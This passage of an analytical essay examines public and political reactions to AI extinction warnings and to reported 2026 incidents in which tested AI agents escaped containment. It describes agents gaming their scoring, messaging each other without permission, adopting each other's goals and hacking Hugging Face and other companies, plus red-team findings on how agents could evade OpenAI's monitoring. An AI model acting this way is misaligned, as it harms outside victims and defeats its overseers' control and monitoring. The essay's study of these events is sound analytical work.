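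The message test shows which messages did badly but not why. The explanation about death is the weakest of the three. It draws on terror management theory, and 21 laboratories that tried to reproduce one of that theory's central findings found no effect. The campaigns against nuclear weapons also reminded people of death, yet they drew large crowds. The explanation about the lack of precedent fits better with research on floods and rare losses. The researchers who ran the message test work for organisations that want people to demand regulation, so they judged each message by whether it might move people to act. A message that fails to do that can still convince people that the danger is real.

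*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how a Harvard audience's views changed over one evening in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk, followed by a discussion and questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI. The typical answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. The respondents had chosen to attend, 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The study therefore shows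 at most that newcomers willing to listen for an hour often find the argument persuasive that evening.

### "No obvious path"

Many critics thought the warnings were far-fetched. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates such risks, quotes a 2023 Washington Post piece that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". An article in The Wire Science argued that there was "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word or pixel to an AI with hostile intent.

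People who give these warnings answer that a capable AI could do great harm without being hostile, by pursuing an ordinary goal that people had specified badly. The objection also concerned the models of its day, and by 2026 companies were selling AI agents that worked for hours on their own. Still, a critic in 2023 was in a position much like Rutherford's in 1933. Nobody had shown how what had been predicted could happen, which was a fair reason for doubt but a poor reason to refuse to investigate.

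Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more detailed case against such warnings on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break the arguments of the podcast's guests into separate premises. LeCun argued that engineers would develop AI gradually and correct its faults as they went. He said that past breakthroughs had always led to countermeasures, and that people's own AI assistants would block manipulative ones much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expected new techniques to spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

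Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who appeared on the podcast soon afterwards, argued that permanent control is impossible because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a fault for a century or more while modifying itself, and people would get no second chance after a fatal error. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two men agreed about what AI could currently do and considered extinction unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI's abilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

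Koçak and colleagues also examined 209 conclusions about extinction from the podcast's guests, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They found that the two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes. This counts against the idea that prominent sceptics know the danger is real but cannot bear to believe it, although what people say on a podcast may differ from their private reasons.

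LeCun's historical argument has the same gap as Landau-Taylor's list of failed forecasts, because nobody would be left to record a danger that killed everyone. Yampolskiy's argument has a different weakness, because he asks for a guarantee that other dangerous technologies don't have. For example, governments have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without one.

Most AI researchers also thought extinction unlikely. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and an average of 16%, that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Under the cost-loss rule, though, a 5% chance of losing everything would justify very expensive precautions if they worked.

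### Distraction from present harms

A June 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This objection can be made whether or not the danger is real. When current and former OpenAI employees published a warning in 2024, a guest in the PBS segment *Current, former OpenAI employees warn company not doing enough* called catastrophe "sort of a hypothetical risk" and turned to deepfakes and misinformation, which were already doing harm.

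*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

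Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. They provide good evidence against the distraction claim as a description of readers' worries, but little evidence about political agendas. The critics were also concerned about newspapers, research funders and legislators, which have limited space, money and time. A parliament that passes one AI law in five years may have to choose what to include, and no survey of readers can show how it will choose.

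The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes their result but objects to Hoes's reference to "sci-fi doom" when announcing it. Her wording shows that someone can reject the distraction argument and still find the warnings faintly ridiculous.

### Why the makers were giving the warnings

Critics also asked what AI companies gained by warning of extinction. The Wire Science article asked "why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and argued that a company gives up far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm its products already do. Others suspected the companies of wanting to make their products sound powerful, or of hoping for regulations that small competitors could not afford to follow.

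If a company would talk about extinction whether or not the danger was real, a listener can ignore its statements. But some people who gave warnings were not advertising AI, though they could still be wrong about it. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement, was a university researcher and was not selling a chatbot. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose his shares.

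The critics' suspicion has some support. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than humans and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work who said it never got that share. A company that believed its own warnings had a strong reason to keep the promise, but if the danger is real, breaking the promise makes it worse.

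### GPT-2, the alarm that people remember

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. Newspapers reported that the program was too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published a copy.

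People who doubt later warnings often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, and the alarm was false for that model. It is weaker evidence against warnings of extinction, because OpenAI had warned of spam and disinformation, which later models have helped people produce. OpenAI had also presented the delay as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The precaution meant waiting nine months for a program of modest use, so it could be worth taking even if the chance of serious misuse was small.

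In March 2025 OpenAI itself joined the critics, publishing an account of its approach to safety that described its caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote on social media that the post seemed to set up a burden of proof in which "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". He was defending his own work, but he was right that a harmless outcome does not show that the caution was excessive.

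### Warnings from staff

Some employees had more information than the public and thought their managers were discounting it. In July 2024 the Sun Journal carried a Washington Post report on the testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. Three people said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through a new test for catastrophic risks in order to meet the launch date. OpenAI had sent employees invitations to a launch party before the testing began. The company denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful.

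Other employees warned for years that the company was not protecting its technology. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said that even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, staff had told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Most of the code was in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

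OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main store does not contain the numerical values that determine how its models behave.

These warnings concerned theft, not loss of control over AI. Reuters published them in November 2026, after events had made them seem more credible. In October OpenAI had disclosed that someone had hidden a recording device in an executive conference room, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers. Several former employees said they were not surprised. Hindsight may partly explain their reaction, since tighter control of the code would not have stopped anyone from planting a microphone. But the engineer had also used an internal AI tool to look up documents on executives' visits to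 Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing, and the employees had complained about that kind of easy access.

### How far the comparison with the space shuttle holds

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are drifting as NASA did before the loss of Challenger. They also cite the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had got used to handling small faults with informal workarounds, and Boeing, which let a flight-control program on its 737 MAX airliner depend on a single sensor. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the government regulator.

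Barkett and colleagues draw four causes of drift from these cases. Three are familiar from Challenger: pressure to keep to a schedule, false reassurance from past success, and the loss of information inside the organisation. The fourth is that outside inspectors come to depend on the organisation they inspect.

They find all four in AI development. Companies race to release models, take an uneventful release as proof that their tests work, and keep safety researchers apart from the people who decide on launches. The companies also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety rules.

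Uneventful AI releases are weaker evidence of safety than the shuttle's safe landings were. NASA kept flying much the same vehicle, so each safe landing was at least slight evidence that the next flight would be safe. But AI companies replace their models with more capable ones every few months, and the safe release of a weak model is little evidence that a stronger one will be safe.

NASA's engineers began with a clear standard for the O-rings and could measure how far they had departed from it. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no mature standard and that its failures are harder to see and measure. This part of the comparison is therefore looser, because it is hard to say that anyone has deviated from a norm nobody has set. The companies' own promises, such as the pledge of 20% of computing power, are better evidence of drift, since outsiders can check whether the companies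 kept them.

Barkett and colleagues also concede that the staff of AI companies think and write far more about these dangers than NASA's or Boeing's did. Their three cases have the same selection bias as Turner's inquiry reports, since all of them ended in disaster. They wrote after the attack on Hugging Face, which they cite, so they had a recent failure in mind when they looked for its causes. The same facts also have an innocent explanation, since a company that loosens a safety rule may have learned that the rule was pointless.

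They suggest using the successive public versions of the companies' safety policies to tell whether the companies are learning or drifting. If they are learning, policy changes should follow new safety findings, and the thresholds for dangerous abilities should become more precise or stricter. If they are drifting, changes should follow rivals' releases, and the wording should become more permissive.

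Timing alone would be a poor guide to whether a rival's release prompted a policy change. If rivals released important models at random times, once a month on average, an unrelated policy change would still have a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of falling within a month after a release. A researcher would do better to judge whether each change made the rule stricter or looser, preferably without knowing its date or which company made it.

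## Reactions to the AI break-ins of 2026

In late July 2026 OpenAI admitted that the AI models that had hacked Hugging Face were its own. The company had been testing AI agents on hacking exercises in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. On 26 August OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports that Muncaster (2026) summarises in *OpenAI*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but 1,206 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages. More than 700 took part in the attack, which reached Hugging Face's internal data. The agents seem to have been looking for information on how OpenAI scored the exercises.

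Other companies then disclosed similar events. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported the same kind of failure at Meta and Google.

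A limited loss of control over AI had now happened, so the reactions can be compared with the pattern while they are still developing.

### Telling people about the attack

The research firm Engagious was testing political messages about AI that summer when news of the break-ins arrived. On 28 and 29 July it held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who registered their reactions on a dial as they listened. A second round followed on 13 and 20 August. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes what changed between the two rounds.

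In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script told the story of the Hugging Face attack in simple terms. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants stopped dismissing future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

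This fits the research on availability, since the story gave people an example they had lacked. The August script included the concession that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, yet they took the danger more seriously than the July groups had. Resembling fiction may do little to discredit a warning when a real event accompanies it.

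The design cannot show how much of the difference came from the story. Engagious does not report the number of participants and did not randomly assign them to scripts. It also changed other parts of the script, replacing an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Both rounds took place after OpenAI's admission, so even the July groups may have included people who had heard the news. The August groups met before OpenAI and METR published their full reports, so they heard an early version of the facts. Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for regulation, and it recorded people's immediate reactions, which may not have lasted.

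Participants in the July groups, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, supported all six policies that Engagious described, including compulsory incident reporting and a way to shut AI down in a crisis. For these policies at least, campaigners did not need the attack to win agreement.

### Polls after the disclosures

Polls show no increase in concern about the pace of AI after the attack. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% of Americans held that view, in a poll by The Economist and YouGov. When the same pollsters asked on 25–27 July, days after OpenAI's admission, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a share of 64%, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, in an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, a month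 after the detailed reports came out. Small differences in wording could explain the drop since May, but the figures would fit a wave of alarm only if those differences also hid a large rise.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the university's March poll. This is a weak test of whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI, because a break-in at a company that most people have never dealt with would not obviously affect their daily lives.

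In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In June 2025, YouGov had found 43% concerned that AI would end the human race. The two questions are too different to show a 30-point rise, because people can be concerned that AI could threaten survival without being concerned that it will end humanity.

Quinnipiac also found that, two months after an attack by AI agents acting on their own, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

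Some evidence does point to growing concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The break-ins may have contributed to the rise. Other plausible causes are that data centres had become an issue in several election campaigns and that company leaders had begun to call publicly for a slowdown.

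Other increases started too early to be a result of the attack. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, so many answered before OpenAI's admission, and the comparison covers more than a year and a half of other news. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, but a yearly comparison cannot isolate the effect of one event.

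The focus groups and the national polls may both be right, because an event can persuade people who hear about it and still barely change national opinion if few people do. Suppose a third of adults had heard about the attack by September and a tenth of those changed their answer because of it. The national figure would move by about 3 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance because the margin of error on the difference between two polls of this size is about 4 points.

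### What voters cared about in November

Before the midterm elections of 3 November, some writers expected AI to matter to voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. At the end of September, 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

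Voters ranked other issues above AI before the midterms. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup on 29 October that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

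In early June, 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. The autumn polls used different questions, so it is unclear from them whether that share had grown. AI was not among the leading issues in those polls, whereas terrorism became one within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities. Polls had found this opposition growing before July.

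### Warning shot, containment failure or publicity

OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" to the company and the world. On this reading, the attack did limited damage but showed that AI agents can cooperate against their operator's wishes. According to Muncaster, OpenAI identified four causes: agents gamed the way they were scored, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. None of these causes is specific to Hugging Face, the target. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if this one could not be contained.

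Another interpretation is that the break-ins were an ordinary security failure caused by human carelessness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reported on 30 July that security researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. OpenAI had said that its models also reached credentials for four accounts on four other services. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that in some of these cases "the front door was left open". Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that the AI had not rented the servers, designed the experiment or lowered the guardrails.

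OpenAI's account supports much of this criticism. The agents began exchanging messages in May. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation that incidentally deleted the messages, but the investigators did not know that the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents had started again. This resembles Turner's incubation period more than the normalisation of deviance, because the shuttle engineers knew about the damaged O-rings and accepted them, whereas OpenAI's investigators dealt with the problem they could see and missed a larger one.

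The two readings conflict less than their supporters suggest. Thomas was asking who is responsible, and Hobbhahn was asking how such systems behave when containment fails. A company's negligence can be to blame for a break-in that also shows what the systems can do. The claim that the attack used only old techniques is also doubtful, since the agents found and used at least one previously unreported software flaw. Four companies had the same kind of failure within a few months, so one company's carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, though a habit that all four share might be.

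Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that journalists and researchers spread the industry's own story about how powerful its products are. At a security conference in Las Vegas, an OpenAI manager called the attack a "watershed moment for computer security". Commentators went further and wrote of AI societies and civilisations. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, wrote that the agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". Higgins also points out that METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and that METR relied on what the company gave it.

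He is right about the exaggeration, which is a clear case of the amplification that researchers find in their chains of messages. His account of the facts is less reliable. He writes that the agents coordinated because they were instructed to, but METR found that OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, which does not fit a publicity stunt. A company can still benefit from an unplanned embarrassment, for example by presenting a security failure as a milestone in AI.

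If carelessness caused the break-ins, they should stop once the companies tighten their security. If the cause was how the companies train their models, the same behaviour should reappear in new forms, and more capable models should be harder to contain. If the story was mainly publicity, outside investigators with full access should find much less than OpenAI described.

### Governments and the courts

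Constantin reported that within days, by 30 July, the attack had prompted appeals for a slowdown in Washington, Berlin and London. President Trump held a summit with the leaders of AI companies at the end of September, but Congress had passed no law on AI by the end of October, according to Mousicos. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that Trump opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage.

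*Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 7 October 2026) described a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most respondents thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, and most wanted new regulations. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who did trust a party divided almost equally between the two. Politicians could therefore expect little reward for acting and little punishment for not acting, as with spending on preparedness.

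Governments did more internationally, at least in their statements. In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI always under human control. Such a channel would have been useful in July. Its success will depend on whether either government is willing to report an embarrassing failure to its main rival.

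On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In judging that claim, the court will have to deal with hindsight, because the messages of May look like an obvious sign of the attack now that everyone knows about it. It would be fairer to ask what a careful company, knowing that it was giving hacking tasks to agents, would have looked for before July. The employees' earlier complaints about security are evidence of a general weakness, but they did not predict this attack.

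### What the companies did

OpenAI changed how it monitors its own agents. Researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, tested its monitoring for three weeks. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways an agent could have avoided detection. It also found that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI said it now monitors all such training, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most powerful. This is the most direct response to what went wrong, and it could continue after people stop thinking about Hugging Face because it consists largely of software and company rules.

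The most publicised response came from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it cannot be counted simply as a result of the break-ins, although it addresses the weaknesses they exposed. The halt in releases addresses a different danger, which is that people might misuse the models.

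The delay may have little effect on the wider race. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue in the meantime.

Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Preset thresholds worked for the asteroid warning of 2025, but the astronomers had an agreed way to calculate the chance of an impact. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's ability by how well it predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities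 for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that this measure would miss much of what makes a model capable and be easy to game.

Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

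### Does anyone need a warning shot?

Many people who worry about AI assume governments will do nothing until an AI system kills a large number of people, and some hope for a limited disaster that would prompt them to act. Others think this underestimates the public and politicians. They argue that concern was already growing, that lost jobs could create pressure for regulation without any catastrophe, and that politicians will take the danger as seriously as a war once they realise it threatens their own lives.

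The history of other dangers gives both sides some support. A comet that hit Jupiter harmed no one but helped win money for finding asteroids, and the 1963 treaty ended most nuclear tests in the atmosphere without a nuclear war having happened first. But governments that understand a danger do not always choose restraint. The American government took the atomic bomb seriously before anybody had built one, and responded by building it. It never agreed with the Soviet Union on how to give such weapons up.

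An alarming event can even speed up a race. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Most Americans had vaguely known that Soviet technology was advancing, but the satellite made it vivid. Within a year Congress had passed a large education spending programme, and the United States was competing in space. People who think the main danger of AI is that China will build it first could likewise conclude from the Hugging Face attack that the United States should move faster, because the attack also showed how effective AI agents can be as hackers.

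Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that warning shots will not slow the race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match people at all intellectual work. The argument uses game theory. In a simplified example, two rivals are racing, and the one that deploys AGI first spends 10 to do so and gains 100, while the other gains nothing. There is a 10% chance that the AGI causes a catastrophe, in which case the prize is destroyed and each rival loses 1,000. Deploying first is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = −20 on average, which is better than letting the rival deploy first, worth −0.1 × 1,000 = −100.

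| Cost of the catastrophe to each rival | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy first | Advantage of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +30 | −50 | 80 |
| 1,000 | −20 | −100 | 80 |
| 10,000 | −920 | −1,000 | 80 |

The advantage of being first is the same however severe the catastrophe is. Both rivals suffer it whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when either compares its two options. A worse catastrophe turns a profitable race into a disastrous one, but it gives neither rival a reason to stop. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A warning shot doesn't change the advantage of being first, so the race continues.

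The example assumes that the rival will deploy if one waits. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which the players choose before the race has begun. In that model, restraint by both is stable if the expected loss from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first. With the same numbers as before, if the rival holds back, deploying is worth −20 and holding back is worth 0, so neither player has a reason to deploy. If both thought that the chance of catastrophe was only 5%, deploying would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = +35, and each would be tempted to deploy.

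A warning shot that raised both rivals' estimates from 5% to 10% could therefore make an agreement possible, if each trusted the other to keep it. In Tan's race, the same change would only reduce the advantage of being first from 85 to 80. The disagreement is about whether companies and governments can still make a credible agreement, and the answer to that is assumed in the calculations.

The autumn of 2026 offers evidence for both views. Tan's model would predict Trump's reason for refusing to slow down. But leaders of competing companies were calling for a slowdown, and Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals. A company that believed coming second meant losing everything would be unlikely to do that, unless it expected a six-week delay to make no difference.

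Tan proposes two ways to change the outcome. The first is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, since a cost that falls on only one rival does not cancel out. California's suit is a small step in this direction. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that the threat of liability for smaller disasters would still encourage caution, because small and large disasters come from the same failures. The second is to share the prize. If the winner in the example kept 55 and gave the loser 45, being first would no longer be an advantage, because the extra 10 would not cover the cost of deploying.

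### Signs of fading

Most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the attack three weeks or more after OpenAI's admission, whereas nearly all Americans had heard of the atomic bomb a year after Hiroshima. Experts, journalists and some politicians were alarmed in 2026, but the polls do not show that the wider public ever was. The issue's lack of priority in November is therefore better described as continued inattention than as forgetting.

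There are some signs of resignation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *Terminator* to the Associated Press for the story in Fortune, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Many of the Americans who said in 1946 that they were not worried about the bomb gave the same reason. One interview cannot show how common this attitude is, but resignation would explain how people can want strict regulation and still vote based on grocery prices.

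People have also made AI part of ordinary life without becoming comfortable with it. A Rutgers survey found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in late 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Yet 48% of daily users were worried about it, about the same as the 50% of all adults. Similarly, the people who stopped remarking on unusual temperatures were still bothered by them. The survey ended on 1 August, so it covers attitudes to AI in general and not reactions to the break-ins.

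The evidence so far suggests that the companies have become more vigilant. OpenAI extended its monitoring and Anthropic delayed its training. But the drift that Vaughan described at NASA took years, and nobody could have detected it in the first few months after a damaged O-ring. A similar drift might show in how the companies treat the next unauthorised message or unexpected internet connection, especially if they classify it as an expected result of testing.

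It is too early to judge several other effects. The court has not decided California's case, the talks between the United States and China have produced no published rules, and Anthropic's delay lasts until at least January 2027. Most of the decline in worry about terrorism after September 2001 happened within months, whereas households drop flood insurance over many years. If interest had been high, a quick loss of it would already be visible five months after the attack on Hugging Face, but a slow decline in precautions would not.
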